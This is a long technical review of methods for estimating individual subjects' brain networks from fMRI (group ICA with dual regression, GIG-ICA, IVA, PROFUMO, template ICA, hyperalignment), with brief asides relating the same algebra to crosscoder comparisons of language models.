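Duda, Iraji and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability and clinical utility of spatially constrained estimates of intrinsic functional networks*, give the formula for a close relative of GIG-ICA that takes its guiding maps from a published template of 53 networks. Let $g$ be a guiding map and $X_i$ the person's scan, rescaled so that its rows are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The algorithm chooses a vector of weights $w$, of length one, so that the map $s = w^{\top}X_i$ maximises

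$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[G(s)]-E[G(\nu)]\big)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}E[g\,s]$$

Here $E$ is an average, $G$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\nu$ is a variable with a bell-curve distribution. The first term grows as the map's histogram departs from a bell curve. The second measures agreement with the guiding map.

GIG-ICA returns only each person's version of the group's networks. Dual regression has the same restriction, but it doesn't test its maps for independence, whereas GIG-ICA can depart from the group's map if a similar map is more independent.

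### Networks that change strength or place

Michael and colleagues compared IVA with group ICA followed by dual regression, which estimates each subject's maps from the group maps. They simulated scans with SimTB, a program that multiplies chosen maps by chosen time courses and adds noise. Each scan covered a single slice of 7,688 voxels at 150 time points. The smaller experiments used five subjects with six networks each.

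When the networks differed only in strength, both methods recovered the maps almost perfectly. Group ICA's maps correlated with the true maps at more than 0.999 and IVA's at more than 0.991, though IVA's maps contained faint traces of other networks. Both also recovered the relative strengths.

The researchers then moved one network, about 10 voxels wide, to a different position in each subject. Its positions in the first and last subjects were up to 25 voxels apart. Correlations with the truth still fell short of 1 by less than 0.005 on average for both methods. Varying a network's size or rotating it reduced the correlations no more than moving it did.

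The algebra of dual regression explains why group ICA copes with such a large shift. The group map of the moving network is smeared across the network's different positions. Errors in a subject's time courses come from $D_iS^{+}$, the part of the subject's deviation that resembles the group maps. As long as the moving network doesn't overlap the others, its deviation resembles only its own group map. Its time course then has the wrong strength but the right shape, so stage two can find the network's true position.

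Overlap is harder for both methods. In a further test, the network moved 35 voxels in the fifth subject and slightly overlapped another network. The two true maps correlated at 0.13, and their time courses were uncorrelated. Group ICA and IVA both removed most of the spatial correlation by giving one map negative weights where the networks met. As a result, the estimated time courses correlated at 0.20 under group ICA and 0.26 under IVA. Requiring independence helps in the four-voxel example because the true maps there are independent, but it produces a false coupling between networks when they aren't.

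### Two moving networks

Michael and colleagues next varied two networks at once. Moving one while resizing or rotating another did little harm. Larger errors appeared when they moved one network and changed the distance between the two separate blobs that make up another. Group ICA remained accurate up to a shift of about 1.5 times the first network's width and three times the second's. Beyond that, its average error jumped to between 0.1 and 0.2, while IVA's hardly changed.

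In the worst subject, the component for the moving network had the correct time course, but its map correlated at about 0.98 with that of the two-blob network. The component for the two-blob network had a good map, but its time course correlated at about 0.98 with that of the moving network.

A short calculation suggests how this can happen. The group analysis kept six patterns, and four networks stayed still, so two places remained for the two that varied. PCA fills places by variance. The moving network is the larger one, and once its positions are far enough apart it can take up both places. Let $a$ be the moving network's true time course and $b$ the two-blob network's, uncorrelated and with unit variance. Both group maps then mostly pick up $a$, and stage one might return

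$$t_1 = a, \qquad t_2 = a + 0.2\,b$$

The second time course correlates with $a$ at 0.98. In stage two, the signal is $a = t_1$ in the moving network's voxels and $b = 5t_2 - 5t_1$ in the two-blob network's voxels. The first map, which should show the moving network, therefore has a weight of 1 there and −5 in the two-blob network. The second map has weights of 0 and 5, which is correct apart from scale. If the two regions are equally large, the first map's correlation with the two-blob network also has a magnitude of 0.98. So a group analysis that misses one network can still produce a good map of it for an individual, while producing a bad map of a network that it found twice.

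Michael and colleagues give a less specific explanation. A network's positions in different people form a chain of partly overlapping regions. Averaging over the group has less power when these regions are spread out, whereas IVA can use the overlap between them. They also tested other back-reconstruction methods in cases with high variability. Group ICA's errors took different forms but remained higher than IVA's.

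A larger simulation had 20 subjects and 15 networks, and every network varied in position, angle and size. Both methods did well when shifts stayed within 4 voxels in either direction, rotations within 20 degrees, and sizes between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original. At the next level of variability, group ICA had much larger errors than IVA, and its maps mixed several networks together. Making the variations follow a bell curve made little difference, although the researchers had expected it to reduce errors because more subjects would be close to the average.

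Allen, Erhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Capturing inter-subject variability with group independent component analysis of fMRI data*, had earlier used the same simulator and judged group ICA more favourably. They found it excellent at capturing differences between subjects, though it captured spatial variability well on the condition that people's activations overlapped moderately. That fits the later results, in which group ICA fails once the chain of positions is stretched too far. Allen and colleagues also recommend estimating a network's strength from its map and time course jointly. Michael and colleagues did this by multiplying the map's maximum by the time course's standard deviation, which avoids having to decide whether the map or the time course has absorbed the difference.

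Nobody knows which of these conditions a real study meets, because it is uncertain how much people's networks vary. Michael and colleagues suggest decomposing a few scans separately and comparing the maps. This gives a rough idea at best, since separate decompositions can also split the same signal differently. The simulated scans were also simpler than real ones. They had no head movement, the time courses of different networks were uncorrelated, and the data were a product of maps and time courses, as ICA assumes.

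### Asking for too many components

The analyst in a simulation knows the correct number of components. To test the effect of choosing the wrong number, Michael and colleagues returned to the five simulated subjects with one network that moved by up to 25 voxels. Group ICA had handled these data almost perfectly with six components, and this time they set the number to nine.

| Correlation | Group ICA | IVA |
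|---|---|---|
| Moving network's map with the true map, in group ICA's worst subject | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| First extra time course with the moving network's | 0.999 | 0.103 |
| Second extra time course with the moving network's | 0.76 | 0.109 |
| Third extra time course with the moving network's | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Group ICA split the moving network into several components. Its map for the worst-affected subject had positive and negative patches where the network lay in other subjects. With IVA, the extra components looked like noise.

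This is the same failure as with two moving networks. The extra components in the group PCA capture the next-largest patterns, and a network that appears in five different positions produces many of these. Each pattern then yields a time course much like the network's own, so the stage-two regressions divide the signal among near-duplicates. Anyone who correlated these time courses would wrongly conclude that several networks were working closely together.

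The larger simulation gave similar results at a level of variability that group ICA had tolerated with the correct number of components. When the true number was 15, requesting 25, 30 and 35 components gave group ICA average map errors of 0.42, 0.52 and 0.57, while IVA's error stayed constant. Michael and colleagues point out that estimating a large number of components had become popular. In group ICA, a high model order damages the maps of real networks that vary between subjects, so ignoring the superfluous components doesn't solve the problem.

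### Common networks and unique ones

IVA's advantage in these tests depended on large differences between subjects. Du, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of IVA and GIG-ICA in Brain Functional Network Estimation Using fMRI*, compared IVA with GIG-ICA on simulated subjects who differed less. Each of the 10 subjects had eight networks, whose positions varied with a standard deviation of five pixels in an image 148 pixels wide.

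GIG-ICA's maps were significantly more accurate at every noise level and scan length for which Du and colleagues list a test. Its time courses were usually more accurate too, although two noise levels showed no clear difference. When the researchers asked for six components instead of the correct eight, IVA's accuracy dropped considerably and GIG-ICA's only slightly. When they asked for ten, both methods lost a little accuracy, and GIG-ICA still had the better maps. Asking for too few components thus seems to reduce IVA's accuracy more than asking for too many, and Michael and colleagues didn't test too few.

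The results changed when the researchers replaced one of the eight networks with a network unique to each subject. For the seven common networks, GIG-ICA was significantly better on four maps and three time courses, and IVA was not significantly better on any. For the unique network, IVA was significantly better on both the map ($t = 4.86$) and the time course ($t = 6.03$).

GIG-ICA's reliance on group maps explains both its strength and its weakness. For a common network, the group's map adds information from nine other scans to a noisy estimate. For a network that only one person has, the other nine scans contain nothing relevant, and the group's eighth map can't resemble ten unrelated networks at once. That map is then a poor guide, but half of the search's score depends on following it. Du and colleagues note that all methods that reconstruct individuals' networks from group maps share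 this limitation.

The test was probably easy for IVA because each person had only one unique network. Once IVA had found the seven common networks, the requirement of independence largely determined the eighth. Several unique networks in one person would be harder to separate, because correlations between subjects don't help separate them. Du and colleagues also ran simulations with more unique networks, and report that these might slightly affect GIG-ICA's estimates of the common ones.

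They recommend GIG-ICA for networks that are consistent across people, including in mental disorders, where they expect differences to be subtle. IVA may suit patients with damage such as a brain tumour, whose networks could be very different from anyone else's. To follow this advice, an analyst has to know beforehand how much the subjects differ, which is often what the study is meant to find out.

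Vu and colleagues avoid choosing by using constrained versions of IVA, which push each subject's maps toward reference maps for some or all of the components. Components without a reference remain free to differ. Earlier versions required every subject's map to reach the same minimum similarity to the reference. The constraint has no effect if that minimum is too low, and the algorithm behaves unpredictably if it is too high. One of the new versions sets a separate minimum for each subject and adjusts it during the search, and the other uses no minimum. The references also make larger studies feasible. Vu and colleagues analysed 98 people with 60 components, while comparable work with the Laplace model had stopped at 64 people and 20 components.

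### Networks that a person lacks

Group ICA, GIG-ICA and IVA each return the same number of components for every subject, so if a subject lacks one of the networks, the method still returns another component in its place.

Michael and colleagues tested this by removing one of the six networks from one of their five subjects. Group ICA's maps were fairly close to the true maps, but it gave that subject a time course for the missing network, with correlation errors between 0.2 and 0.8. Its time courses for the other four subjects were more accurate. IVA's errors stayed below 0.06, which suggests that the component it estimated in place of the missing network resembled none of the real networks. When the researchers gave the network to only one subject, IVA was again accurate. Group ICA assigned the network to the four subjects who lacked it, and in some of them its time course correlated with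 those of other networks.

Dual regression can't avoid this, because a regression returns a coefficient for every map it receives. If the map covers a region where the subject has no such network, the time course will consist of noise or the signal from part of a neighbouring network. Stage two then identifies the voxels that follow this time course, and there will usually be some.

Standardising the results makes the mistake harder to spot. An absent network should at least be weak, but Michael and colleagues rescaled all maps to the same range and all time courses to unit variance before comparing them, and GIG-ICA produces standardised maps automatically. After that, noise can look as strong as a real network. (A crosscoder keeps this information in the length of its decoder vectors.)

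Du and colleagues also simulated missing networks, giving five subjects eight networks and the other five seven. GIG-ICA was more accurate than IVA whether the researchers asked for seven components or eight. But they measured accuracy by correlating each estimate with the true network, which can't be done for a network the subject lacks. The result therefore shows that GIG-ICA recovers the networks subjects have, but gives little evidence about what it reports for networks they lack.

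A map and time course attributed to a subject are therefore no evidence that the subject has the network. To test whether they do, an analyst could remove the component and check whether the remaining components explain that subject's scan just as well.

### Real scans

With real scans there is no true map to compare against, so Du and colleagues asked whether the methods gave consistent results for the same person. They used 75 resting scans from 25 healthy people. Each person had one scan and then, 5 to 16 months later, two more about 45 minutes apart. The measure of reliability was the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

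$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between people and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance from measurement error. A method that gives everyone the same map can't score well on this measure, because $\sigma_p^2$ would be zero.

GIG-ICA had higher average reliability than IVA at all five model orders, from 20 to 100 components, over both the short and the long interval. With 30 components, IVA was slightly more reliable for 4 of the 12 networks, but its reliability was very low for some of the others, including the sensorimotor network.

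The comparison covered only networks that both methods found and whose group-level maps correlated above 0.5. This was necessary for a fair match, but it probably excluded the networks that vary most between people, where IVA should do best. Du and colleagues also ran IVA only once per setting, and they mention that choosing the most reliable of several runs might improve it.

Du and colleagues also examined how the networks' time courses correlate and whether the networks form distinct clusters. With 100 components, GIG-ICA scored 1.33 on a standard measure of clustering and IVA scored 0.51. This gap is hard to interpret. The measure can't exceed 1 when all connections are positive, so GIG-ICA's score must depend partly on the negative correlations it found between two of its clusters. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the true organisation is unknown.

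Stable results can also come partly from the templates that guide the analysis. Duda and colleagues found that the first three to three and a half minutes of a scan gave network maps that correlated at 0.85 with those from the full five minutes. They had expected template guidance to stabilise estimates from short scans. But two maps pulled toward the same template will resemble each other even if the scan contributes little. The shorter recording was also part of the longer one, which makes their maps more alike. The ICC is a stricter test because it is high only when differences between people persist.

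The methods can also be compared by how well their output separates patients from healthy people. Jing, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Capturing Individual Variability in Spatial and Temporal Properties of Resting-State fMRI*, with 53 people who had mild cognitive impairment and 100 who were healthy. Using the sensorimotor network, IVA classified 77.8% correctly, GIG-ICA 71.9% and group ICA 70.6%. Using the default mode network, the three methods classified 75.8%, 75.2% and 71.9% correctly. Labelling everyone healthy would have been right 65.4% of the time. Jing and colleagues also found more variability among the patients than among the healthy people, and the simulations favour IVA when subjects vary more. The result agrees with the simulations in direction, but IVA's lead over GIG-ICA amounts to nine of the 153 people for the sensorimotor network and one for the default mode network,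 which is weak evidence for preferring IVA in patients.

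## Differences in shape read as differences in connectivity

Many studies compare people by functional connectivity, the correlation between the time courses of two brain networks or regions. As in the four-voxel example, a shift in one network's position can make two networks appear correlated when they are not. Bijsterbosch, Woolrich and colleagues estimated how much of the connectivity measured in real people could come from differences in their network maps, in *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions* (2018).

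### Simulated people with identical connectivity

They used resting scans of about 820 people from the Human Connectome Project. For each person they calculated a network matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of time courses. They then related the brain measures to behaviour through canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of behavioural measures and the weighted sum of brain measures that correlate most strongly across people.

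Seventeen brain measures, including spatial maps and network matrices, gave much the same result. People at one end of the scale tended to report high life satisfaction and score well on tests of fluid intelligence, while people at the other end used more tobacco, alcohol and cannabis. So either people really differ in both shape and connectivity, or differences in one are affecting estimates of the other.

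To find out, the researchers built artificial scans. A method called PROFUMO, described below, had already split each real scan into maps, time courses and amplitudes. They replaced some of these parts with the group average, then multiplied the parts back together. For instance, to give everyone the same connectivity, they replaced the correlations between each person's time courses with the group's. They then added noise, ran dual regression with 200 standard group maps, and compared the resulting network matrices with the real ones.

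| What varied between the simulated people | Correlation with the real pattern of differences between people | Share of variance | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0% | 0.65 |
| Amplitudes | 0.15 | 2% | 0.69 |
| Maps | 0.54 | 29% | 0.72 |
| Maps and amplitudes | 0.60 | 36% | 0.71 |
| Connectivity | 0.65 | 42% | 0.69 |

The row for maps matters most. Everyone in that simulation had the same connectivity, yet dual regression returned network matrices that differed between people in much the same way as the real ones. The lower figure of 29% comes from one set of group maps. The paper's main figure, up to 62%, is the highest across the ways of dividing the brain that the researchers tried.

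Connectivity did better than maps in this table, so the simulation doesn't rule out real differences in connectivity. Maps did better in a second test, which measured how well each simulation reproduced a person's differences from the group average. The correlations were about 0.65 for maps and 0.44 for connectivity.

The correlations in the last column also need careful reading, because canonical correlation analysis maximizes correlation and here had 100 variables on each side. Even the simulation without any individual differences reached 0.65, which was no better than chance in a permutation test ($p = 0.32$). The value of 0.72 for maps was far beyond chance but only slightly higher than the others.

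A network's map records how strongly each region takes part, so it can also contain something like connectivity. To remove differences in strength, the researchers reduced the map values to 1, 0 and −1. In one version, they also gave every map the same number of non-zero points. Spatial differences still had a strong effect, which suggests that the location and shape of regions matter more than their size or strength.

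Another experiment used only real scans. The same people had done tasks in the scanner, and the task scans can locate regions in each person without a group map. The researchers derived 15 basic maps from the task scans, in a group version and an individual version, and used each version to extract time courses from the resting scans. Network matrices based on the individual maps predicted behaviour considerably less well than those based on the group maps ($p = 0.0005$). No network matrix was significantly related to behaviour after the researchers removed whatever the spatial maps could explain, but the spatial maps still were after the reverse adjustment.

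This is good evidence that much of what looks like a stable difference in connectivity between people is a difference in shape. It doesn't rule out changes in connectivity within a person, for example between rest and a task.

### Misalignment and overlap

The 2018 paper suggested that group maps might fit some people badly. In *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions revisited*, Bijsterbosch, Beckmann and colleagues (2019) re-examined the question in 1,004 people and gave a different explanation.

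They first tested whether dual regression works despite misalignment. The Human Connectome Project provides the same scans aligned in several ways. One method matches the folds of the cortex, and a better one also uses functional maps and other features. In 22 people, the researchers ran a separate ICA on each person's scans and treated the result as the truth. Dual regression matched this result about equally well under both methods, even though the group maps came from the better one. It did much worse when the scans had been aligned as three-dimensional volumes, which is less accurate. So slight misalignment probably doesn't explain the 2018 result, but misalignment may well matter in the many studies that use volumes.

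The new explanation is that brain networks overlap, while ICA assumes that they are spatially independent. Let $T$ hold the true time courses in its columns and $S$ the true maps, and let a prime mark a transpose. The paper writes the scan as

$$Y = TQQ'S'$$

The estimated time courses are $TQ$ and the estimated maps are $Q'S'$. Taken literally, this equals the true product $TS'$ only if $QQ'$ is the identity, which makes $Q$ a rotation. But a rotation can't turn correlated maps into uncorrelated maps of unit variance. The argument works if $Q$ is any invertible matrix and its inverse takes the place of $Q'$:

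$$Y = (TQ)(Q^{-1}S')$$

Suppose the true maps and time courses all have unit variance, with correlation matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$. The estimated maps then have covariance $Q^{-1}C_S(Q^{-1})'$. ICA requires this to be the identity, so $QQ' = C_S$. Several matrices satisfy this equation, and the one that alters the maps least is the symmetric square root of $C_S$. The estimated time courses have covariance $Q'C_TQ$. With this choice of $Q$, if the true time courses are uncorrelated ($C_T = I$), that covariance is $Q'Q = C_S$, so the correlation that ICA removed from the maps reappears in full in the time courses.

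For two networks whose maps correlate at $\rho$ and whose time courses correlate at $\tau$, the estimated connectivity becomes

$$\frac{\rho+\tau}{1+\rho\tau}$$

If both true correlations are 0.25, the estimate is 0.47. A second person with the same true connectivity but no overlap would have an estimate of 0.25. An analyst comparing the two would find a large difference in connectivity where there was only a difference in shape.

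Bijsterbosch and colleagues confirmed the effect in 50 simulated subjects. Each had two networks, which shared a quarter of their voxels and were in the same place in every subject. ICA gave the overlapping region too little weight and introduced negative weights elsewhere. Dual regression then overestimated the correlation between the time courses and underestimated the correlation between the maps. Each map and time course individually matched the truth closely, so checking components one at a time would have missed the error.

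The real scans showed a related pattern. Across 1,225 pairs of networks in 1,004 people, pairs with less spatial correlation tended to have higher connectivity, the reverse of what one might expect. The paper attributes this to the second stage of dual regression, which multiplies by the inverse of the time courses' covariance. That inverse has negative entries for two networks with positively correlated time courses. In noiseless data this factor cancels out and the maps come back uncorrelated, but when there is noise, it makes the errors in the two maps negatively correlated, as in any regression on two similar predictors.

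How much real networks overlap is harder to establish. In one example, ICA and PROFUMO found nearly the same two networks. The two methods' maps correlated at 0.84 for one network and 0.80 for the other. But PROFUMO's two maps correlated with each other at 0.46, while ICA's didn't correlate at all. ICA's result follows from its assumption, so it isn't evidence against overlap. But PROFUMO also makes assumptions, and there are no known true maps to check its result against.

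### A corrected dual regression

Bijsterbosch and colleagues propose adding two stages to dual regression. The third stage fits separate bell curves to the background, strong positive and strong negative weights in the subject's maps. It then sets every weight within two standard deviations of the background's mean to zero. The fourth stage regresses the scan on these thresholded maps to get new time courses, which the analyst uses to compute connectivity. Thresholding helps because ICA partly relies on small background weights to cancel the correlation between overlapping maps. Removing those weights can restore the overlap in the maps.

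They tested the method on simulated scans with 15 networks, concentrating on pairs whose true maps overlapped. Thresholded dual regression came closest to the true connectivity, while PROFUMO was better at recovering the maps and their overlap. Thresholding would probably not repair the four-voxel example, where the false weight of −1 is as large as the genuine weights. The researchers advise against using thresholded maps to test for differences in shape, since setting a separate threshold for each subject could bias the comparison.

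In the real data, the corrected connectivity had a weaker relationship with behaviour. Its behavioural scores correlated at 0.14 with the earlier scale running from life satisfaction to drug use, down from 0.42 before the correction. After the researchers removed what spatial overlap could explain, the correlation was 0.01. This drop would be expected if the original relationship came largely from shape. It would also happen if thresholding discarded real information, but the simulations make that less likely. The correction only modestly separated spatial overlap from connectivity, reducing the variance they shared from 29.6% to 26.8%.

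ICA's assumption is not the only source of the error. In a simulation in *Modelling subject variability in the spatial and temporal characteristics of functional modes*, Harrison, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2020) gave dual regression the true group maps, and its connectivity estimates were still biased. The bias arises whenever a person's networks overlap differently from the group's. This also connects the two explanations, because in the four-voxel example the group's networks don't overlap, but moving one of them makes this person's networks overlap.

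### Estimating the group and its members together

Harrison and colleagues instead fit the group and all its members in one model, PROFUMO. For run $r$ of subject $i$, it has the form

$$Y_{ir} = A_{ir}H_{ir}S_i + E_{ir}$$

where $E_{ir}$ is noise. Each person has one set of maps $S_i$ for all runs, while the time courses $A_{ir}$ and the amplitudes on the diagonal of $H_{ir}$ can change from run to run. Separating the amplitudes keeps a network that fluctuates strongly from looking like one with a different shape.

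The model is hierarchical, meaning each person's values vary around group values that the model also estimates. For every voxel in every network, it estimates the probability that the voxel belongs to the network, the average weight if it does, and how much that weight varies between people. These group values inform each person's maps, which in turn refine the group values. The model also describes connectivity at the group level and requires the time courses to be as smooth as the slow blood response would make them, but it does not require the maps to be independent.

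In simulations, PROFUMO recovered connectivity without the bias of dual regression, though its advantage was smaller when the simulated data included artefacts. The method requires a lot of computation. Fitting it to data from a thousand people in the Human Connectome Project meant estimating about 25 billion parameters, which took 110 hours on 18 processor cores.

A model like this could produce cleaner maps just by making everyone look like the average. Harrison and colleagues tested for that in two ways. The maps of identical twins resembled each other more than those of fraternal twins, and the difference was larger for PROFUMO than for dual regression. In 42 people who were scanned a second time, PROFUMO's maps were also better at distinguishing each person from everyone else. Moving all the maps closer to the average would make every pair more alike, so it can't account for either result.

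Dual regression's amplitude estimates predicted the size and thickness of people's cortical areas better than they predicted people's behaviour. Amplitude is supposed to describe activity, so this suggests that anatomical differences had affected the estimates.

PROFUMO may have the opposite bias. It finds only weak connectivity between networks, which *Bayesian brain mapping* (Derman, Da Silva Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the model favoring independent time courses. If this is right, PROFUMO puts some real connectivity into its maps, just as ICA puts overlap into its time courses. Because the 2018 simulations used maps from PROFUMO, some of the 62% that looked purely spatial could then be connectivity. The test with simplified maps makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because connectivity could also influence which regions a map includes.

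### Borrowing from the population

Template ICA can estimate one new person's networks without fitting everyone at once. *Template Independent Component Analysis* (Mejia, Nebel and colleagues, 2019) uses a large database to calculate the average weight of every voxel in each network and how much that weight varies between people. Together these form the template, which the analyst uses as a prior, an expectation set before seeing the new person's scan.

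Building the template requires separating real differences between people from noise. Mejia and colleagues run dual regression on two sessions per person. The difference between the two results contains only noise, so half of its variance estimates the noise variance. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the variance between people.

The effect of the prior is easiest to see for one voxel in one network. Let $x$ be the noisy estimate from a person's scan, $s_0$ the population average, $\sigma_p^2$ the variance between people and $\sigma_e^2$ the noise variance. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate is

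$$\hat{s} = s_0 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(x-s_0)$$

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The fraction kept is the ICC, the measure of reliability in the previous section, so if a measurement is 80% reliable, the estimate keeps 80% of the person's departure from the average.

Suppose the average weight is 1 and both variances, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, are 0.25, so the estimate keeps half of each departure from the average. Shrinkage then cuts the average squared error across the population from 0.25 to 0.125. But for someone whose true weight is 3, four standard deviations above the average, the shrunken estimate will be 2 on average, and the expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.06. Shrinkage increases the expected squared error for anyone whose squared departure from the average exceeds $2\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2$. With these numbers, that is about 8%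 of people at any one voxel.

Mejia and colleagues built a template of 16 networks from 461 people and tested it on 20 others, each scanned on two days. With 15-minute scans, template ICA was 75% to 259% more reliable than dual regression, depending on the network. For 15 of the 16 networks, template ICA was more reliable with five minutes of scanning than dual regression was with ten.

Multiplying everyone's departure by the same fraction can't raise the ICC at a voxel, because it reduces the variance between people and the noise variance by the same factor. The improvement must have other sources. Template ICA estimates the time courses better and removes noise components particular to each scan. The study's summary measure also combines many voxels, so it improves when departures at the noisiest voxels shrink most.

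However, a reliable estimate can still be wrong for an unusual person. The person with a true weight of 3 would get an estimate near 2 on both days, which looks like a consistent measurement. A template, like the group maps in GIG-ICA, is no useful guide to networks unique to one person. Its variance is small in an unusual location, so estimates there are pulled especially strongly toward the average.

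### Recent template methods

Derman and colleagues extended template ICA in October 2026 so that it can start from other kinds of network map, including atlases that assign each point of the brain to a single network. The resulting individual maps can overlap even if the networks in the atlas don't. An optional second prior covers connectivity. They built ready-made priors from 348 healthy young adults, and fitting one scanning session took seven minutes on a single processor thread.

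They also measured the shrinkage directly in 10 people. Where a network was moderately or strongly active, estimates moved about 10% of the way from the person's own data to the population average. In background regions they moved 40% to 50% of the way. This suits most people, because weights in the background are mostly noise. But if a stroke or unusual development had placed part of someone's network in a region that is background for everyone else, the method would considerably weaken that part in the estimate.

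Shrinkage can also create false differences between groups. In the one-voxel example, suppose patients and healthy volunteers all have a true weight of 2, but the volunteers' scans are four times as long, which cuts their noise variance to a quarter. The average estimate is then 1.8 for the volunteers and 1.5 for the patients. Derman and colleagues warn of this and recommend comparing only people with similar amounts of data. Their software reports the degree of shrinkage so that analysts can look for outliers. They also advise against using priors from healthy young adults for children, the elderly or people with neurological conditions.

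Suitable populations can be hard to find. *Individual patterns of functional connectivity in neonates* (Derman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) built priors for newborns from 35 infants. The 2026 paper found that 25 people are enough for a stable average but recommends at least 50 to 100 for the variance. The variance determines how far each estimate moves toward the average, so an error in it affects unusual infants most. The newborn study also created its two sessions by cutting each scan in half. Anything that lasted for the whole scan, such as sleep, would count as a lasting difference between infants and make the estimates move too little toward the average.

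### Comparing both factors in a crosscoder

The algebra behind the overlap problem applies to any factorisation, so constraining one factor of a shared dictionary can also make a real difference in that factor appear as a difference in the other. No published work seems to have tested this for crosscoders in these terms, but a small example shows how it could mislead an auditor.

Suppose a model represents apology as a direction $d$ and uses it equally strongly in customer-service and legal text. After fine-tuning, it still uses $d$ at full strength in customer-service text but not at all in legal text. If a crosscoder's shared apology feature is active on both kinds of text, in equal amounts, the least-squares decoder vector is $d$ for the old model and $d/2$ for the new one. An auditor who looked only at decoder vectors would conclude the concept had weakened everywhere.

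With a larger dictionary, the crosscoder could learn two features instead. One would be active on customer-service text, with decoder vector $d$ in both models. The other would be active on legal text, with $d$ in the old model and zero in the new one. The second feature would look exclusive to the old model, although the new model still has the concept. (A sparsity penalty can produce false exclusive features in another way, which a later section covers.)

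Applying a single SAE to both models can lead to the opposite mistake. If fine-tuning rotates the direction for apology by 60 degrees, its projection onto the old decoder vector is half as long. The concept would then seem half as active, even though it is equally active along its new direction.

An auditor therefore has to compare both decoder vectors and activations. For a crosscoder, the auditor would use each model's own activations to estimate how strongly that model uses each decoder vector in each text. In the apology example, this would show full use in customer-service text and none in legal text. This resembles the fourth stage of thresholded dual regression, which re-estimates a person's time courses from that person's own maps. It is harder for a language model because a dictionary with more features than hidden units allows many exact solutions, so the auditor needs a further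 assumption, such as sparsity, to choose among them.

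## Aligning brains through a shared film or story

Most of the methods so far match people by anatomy, so they work best when a given voxel has much the same function in everyone. Other methods match people by time, as Svensén and colleagues did. Everyone watches the same film or hears the same story, so the time courses are shared and each person has their own spatial weights. A crosscoder has the same design, with text in place of the film or story.

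### Rotating one brain onto another

Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) introduced a method called hyperalignment in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and took 1,000 voxels per person from the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps recognise faces and objects. The voxel values at one moment of the film define a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Over the whole film, these points trace a path. If two brains represent the same distinctions with differently arranged voxels, their paths have the same shape but different orientations.

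Hyperalignment turns the paths until they coincide as closely as possible. With the scans laid out as before, one row per moment and one column per voxel, it looks for matrices $R_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert Y_iR_i - M\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the average of the $Y_iR_i$ over all subjects. Each $R_i$ must be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate and reflect the path but not stretch it, so the distances between moments stay the same. For a fixed target $M$, the best rotation has an exact formula. If the singular value decomposition of $Y_i^{\top}M$ is $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, then $R_i = UV^{\top}$. The researchers aligned the second person to the first, the third to the average of those two, and so on, then went through the group again with the overall average as the target.

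They tested the rotations by computing them from one half of the film and applying them to the other. They took an 18-second segment of one person's scan and searched more than 1,000 segments of the other people's averaged scans for the most similar one. They also used the film rotations to classify scans from a different experiment, in which ten of the people looked at still pictures of faces and objects and the other 11 looked at animals.

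| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Other people's scans, matched by anatomy | Other people's scans, hyperaligned | The person's own scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-second film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, other people's scans were as useful for classifying what a person was viewing as that person's own scans. This is good evidence that the region encodes much the same information in different people, though arranged differently. However, in the face and object test, the classifier trained on other people's scans had 441 examples and the one trained on the person's own had 49, so the larger sample may have made up for some real differences between people.

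The method is still in use. For example, *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* describes estimating rotations from an hour of the same film and then applying them to each person's data from a separate experiment.

### The shared response model

Hyperalignment starts with as many dimensions as there are voxels. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, published in 2015, chose a smaller number $k$ from the start:

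$$X_i = W_iS + E_i, \qquad W_i^{\top}W_i = I$$

Here $X_i$ is the transpose of $Y_i$, with voxels in rows and moments in columns. The $k$ rows of $S$ are the time courses that all subjects share (in earlier sections, $S$ stood for spatial maps). The $k$ columns of $W_i$ are subject $i$'s own maps, and $E_i$ is what the model doesn't explain. In a crosscoder, the feature activations correspond to $S$ and the decoder vectors to the columns of $W_i$.

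The basic fitting procedure alternates between two steps. One step fixes the maps and sets $S$ to the average of $W_i^{\top}X_i$ over all subjects. The other fixes $S$ and computes each $W_i$ with the formula from hyperalignment, now using the decomposition of $X_iS^{\top}$. Chen and colleagues' full version adds a probability distribution for the shared response and a separate noise level for each subject.

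They also tried minimising the disagreement $\lVert W_i^{\top}X_i - S\rVert^2$ instead of the reconstruction error $\lVert X_i - W_iS\rVert^2$. With fewer features than voxels, the more the model reduced disagreement, the worse it recognised pictures. One way to reduce disagreement is to choose directions in which everyone's signal is close to zero, and therefore nearly identical. Requiring the model to reconstruct the scans rules this out. The same danger exists for any dictionary whose training rewards agreement between models.

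Chen and colleagues describe the requirement that the maps be orthonormal as a computational tool, and see no reason to expect real response patterns to be orthogonal. The requirement also limits what the model can show about individuals. Every column of $W_i$ has length one, so the model gives everyone every feature at the same strength. Someone who lacks a response still gets a full-length column for it, fitted to noise or to some other signal. A crosscoder avoids this because its decoder vectors can differ in length between models.

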